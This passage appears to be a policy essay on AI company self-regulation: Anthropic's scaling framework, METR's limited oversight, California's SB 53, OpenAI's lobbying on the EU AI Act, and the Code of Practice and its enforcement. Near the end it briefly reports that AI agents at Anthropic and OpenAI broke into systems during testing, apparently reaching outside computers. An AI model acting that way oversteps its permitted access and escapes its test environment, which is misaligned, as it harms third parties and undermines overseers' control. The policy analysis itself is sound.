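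Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access like that of employees. He compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. By the definition used here, METR's reviews are not independent oversight, because Anthropic chooses the reviewer and METR cannot impose consequences.

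Cotra points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so even an independent auditor would have little to check a company's claims against. A government inspector would have the same difficulty, but one with legal powers could at least demand the evidence.

### The case for frameworks, and California's law

Frameworks have changed what companies do. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological questions to meet its own ASL-3 standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. The people who build a model also know most about how it might fail, and they can revise a document faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework in under three years. That speed has helped it correct mistakes, but it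 also let the company drop the promise to pause.

The best argument for frameworks may be that lawmakers have built on them. New York's RAISE Act, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 all draw on the idea. SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must explain how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks, choose safeguards and protect model weights. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

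SB 53 does not specify the thresholds or the safeguards. It also does not require the state to approve a model before release, or an outside auditor to examine it.

If Anthropic had put its promise to pause in a framework under SB 53, and then kept training when the promise required it to stop, the attorney general could have sued. But Anthropic could have removed the promise first, because the law lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both in February anyway.

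Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could cover a false claim in a voluntary document, but it does not oblige the company to keep every promise it makes there.

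SB 53 therefore answers about half of Schaake's objection, because a company still writes its own framework but is no longer the only judge of whether it has followed it. The fines are also small for the largest developers. Anthropic, for example, raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares in November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

The reporting duties may matter more than the fines. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and large developers must also regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Schaake has argued since 2023 that the companies' monopoly on information is the main obstacle to regulating them. California's officials now have a legal right to some of that information, but they still depend on the companies to assess and summarize the risks.

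## Lobbying over the EU AI Act and the oversight she wants instead

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over AI companies than California's law does, and companies were trying to shape the Act two years before it passed. OpenAI is Schaake's main example of a company that asks for regulation and then resists it.

In May 2023, the week after he asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, "but if we can't comply we will cease operating", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". By that Friday, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave. He also promised to open a European office, which Schaake called a return to the "charm offensive" in the column that Today in the Markets reposted.

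Altman's threat was conditional, and a company that cannot obey a law has little choice but to leave the market. He revealed more on the same trip when he told Reuters that the current draft would be "overregulating", "but we have heard it's going to get pulled back" (DW, 2023). He expected Brussels to weaken the bill, and his company had already asked it to.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

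*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and human oversight. In September the company followed up with a seven-page paper, in which it argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

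In the paper, OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting a job description, or writing exam questions for a person to check.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". This doesn't prove that OpenAI caused either change, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction. Some of the requests were also reasonable, since a program that drafts a job description is less dangerous than one that decides who gets the job.

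The dates also weaken the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI sent its paper eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate, and he could have changed his mind in between. The company told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the separate category Parliament created for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data.

Schaake's criticism better fits another part of the paper, where OpenAI described its own safeguards as "industry-leading" and appeared to suggest that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Leufer summed this up as "trust us to self-regulate". He added that the company boasts about its safeguards but rejects proposals to make them the legal minimum.

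### "Mandatory self-regulation"

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) calls the phrase an oxymoron because self-regulation cannot be mandatory.

France and Germany had their own companies to protect. In Time, Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, listed France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha among the opponents of regulation, along with a few large American companies. An alliance of 45,000 small digital businesses supported it. Kaljulaid argued that if the makers of large models had no duties, the legal and financial burden would probably fall on the start-ups that use those models.

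The three governments lost the main argument, and the final Act made the duties binding. But it kept codes as a way for companies to show that they meet them.

Lobbying does not always end in regulatory capture. The documents are good evidence of lobbying, some of it apparently successful, but weak evidence of capture, since the legislators who dropped the amendment OpenAI disliked also imposed new duties on its models. Campaigners estimated that technology companies had spent over €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, according to Verdict (2025), but this figure measures effort and is weak evidence of results. The proposal of November 2023 came closest to capture, because governments were defending a position that suited their national companies, but other lawmakers stopped them.

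### What Schaake proposes

Schaake set out her own demands before Altman testified, in an early May column that Today in the Markets reposted as *Regulating AI will put companies and governments at loggerheads*. She wants to shift power from AI developers to the rest of society. Only the largest technology companies have the data and computing power to develop AI, she writes, and even Stanford, a wealthy university that trains many of their engineers, cannot match them. She also wants lawmakers to be able to see the inner workings of AI systems, and she wants regulation to be "flexible and firmly enforceable" because the technology will keep changing after a law passes.

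In her June column she called for independent research and realistic risk assessments, so that people could debate new laws using facts. She also wanted guidelines for enforcing existing laws. In a March 2024 column listed by Project Syndicate, she and Steven Schuurman urged policymakers to prioritize the social impact of innovation over industry profits.

She is clearer about her aims than about how to achieve them. In the May column she names no measure that would give universities or the public more power. Her most concrete suggestion there is that companies log the effects whenever they adjust a system's settings. Logs would make it easier to inspect a product that keeps changing, but only if inspectors have the right to read them.

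It is also hard to make a rule both flexible and firmly enforceable. If a law names the exact test that a model must pass, a regulator can easily tell whether the company ran it, but the test may be useless within a year. A duty to "reduce serious risks" will last much longer, but the company can dispute what it means. To address this, the EU put broad duties in the AI Act and the details in a Code of Practice, which experts can revise without passing a new law.

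### The Code she helped to write

In September 2024 the Commission named Schaake chair of the working group on "internal risk management and governance" at AI companies, in an announcement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). She was one of 13 independent experts who led the drafting. Almost 430 organisations and individuals had sent comments, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting.

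The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53 of the Act, which requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Its chapter on safety and security covers Article 55, which requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and security.

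The European Commission says that, for companies that sign the Code, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow it. A company that refuses must demonstrate compliance "through other means" and can expect more questions. Both have the same duties. This is the main difference from the White House pledges, which placed no duties on companies that declined to sign.

About 26 companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among them, as were Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had fought binding rules two years earlier. Meta refused, saying that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright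 duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### Who had the drafters' ear

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving privileged access during the drafting to a few leading American companies that wanted a weaker text. Schaake had made the same complaint about Washington. Other critics said that the pace and the technical knowledge required kept people out, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), although some of them praised the process as inclusive.

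Companies that make general-purpose models did have special access. They attended their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments. The Commission had announced this arrangement in advance and promised to share the minutes with all participants. It also had reason to meet these companies separately, since they would have to follow the Code and knew most about the technology. Schaake had rejected a similar argument from Eric Schmidt, but Schmidt wanted companies to develop the rules themselves, whereas independent experts wrote the Code.

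Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, said that the companies had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code". IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that he and several colleagues also accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. But Benifei and Michael McNamara, one of those colleagues, welcomed the finished Code as a balance between industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

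Schaake has said little publicly about these disputes. When a letter criticizing the draft appeared in March 2025, she told Fortune (2025) that it was strong on the law's scope and that the drafters looked forward to "engaging with all stakeholders". A fuller account may have to wait, because the chairs agreed not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the Commission's approval.

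Concessions and unequal access are signs of industry influence, but they do not prove that the Code serves the industry. Whether it does depends partly on what the Commission does when a company fails to comply with it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office can now demand information from companies and fine them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explained to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the White House accord, which has no legal force, with EU fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover.

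The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, while California's law allows at most $1 million for each violation.

About three weeks after it gained these powers, the Commission sent companies requests for information about their safety practices. The news service MLex reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients, so Meta came under scrutiny despite refusing to sign the Code. The requests address Schaake's complaint about the companies' monopoly on information more directly than any pledge could.

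On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover such tests because of its research exemption.

The exemption dates from the 2023 negotiations, when Parliament's negotiators offered to exclude basic research, development and pre-commercial prototyping to leave room for innovation. This made sense if a model could do little harm before its release. Article 2(8) of the final Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test which reaches a stranger's computer is in the real world. A company could answer that it meant to run a simulation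 and that an accident does not change what kind of test it was. If the company is right, the Act has a gap at the stage where some of the most alarming incidents have happened.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply in August 2026. After opposition from large technology companies, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, as Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) reported. An official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and delayed some of the rules until August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

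The delay postponed the rules against harms like discrimination in hiring, which Schaake had wanted lawmakers to address first. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The delay is better evidence of industry influence than OpenAI's 2022 paper, because legislators had already passed these rules when companies pressed for more time. Supporters call the delay pragmatic, but the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* objects that the Commission should have assessed the delay's effects and consulted the public before proposing it.

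The Commission has also withdrawn a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to revive it, but that the Commission defended its decision in October. The law would have made lawsuits easier, giving people outside the companies some power to act without waiting for the AI Office.

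### Slow, costly and vague

Schaake warned in May 2023 that adopting and applying an AI law "will take years". The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the maker of a general-purpose model until 2026. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, calls the Act a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers added generative AI to a bill designed for something else (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). But he also wants companies to stop regulating themselves and favors basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody, which is close to what Schaake wants.

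Schaake argues that policy itself needs to innovate to overcome its slowness. The Code is a fair example, since the drafters finished it in about ten months, but they could work that fast only because legislators had already spent three years on the Act.

European executives have complained about cost since 2023, when a group of them warned in an open letter that the Act would leave European companies behind. Georg Ringe, a co-founder of the Hamburg Network for AI & Law, told Fortune (2023) that the rules would burden start-ups most, while the big players probably had little to worry about. If he is right, strict regulation could protect the companies Schaake most wants to restrain. The Act reduces this danger by applying its most demanding duties only to the few companies with the most advanced models. But its rules on high-risk uses reach many smaller companies, so the argument for delaying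 those rules is stronger.

In a Social Europe article, Schaake and Max von Thun blame the danger to Europe's technological future on Trump, Big Tech and the continent's "own flawed competitiveness obsession". The Jacques Delors Centre offers some support, arguing that looser rules might not mainly benefit European companies because foreign ones dominate the market. This is a good reason to doubt that deregulation would produce a European rival to OpenAI, but it does not show that the rules are cheap for a small European company that has to hire a lawyer to read them.

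Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament doubt the EU can shape AI at all when most leading developers are based elsewhere. Europe's power over those companies depends on whether they want to sell there. Altman's quick retreat in 2023 suggests that OpenAI wanted to, at least before it knew what complying with the final rules would cost.

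The hardest objection for Schaake to answer is that the rules are vague. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, much as it does in its own safety framework, but the Commission can now demand its reasons and reject them. If the Commission fines a company for doing too little, however, it will have to say how much would have been enough, and the company can contest that in court.
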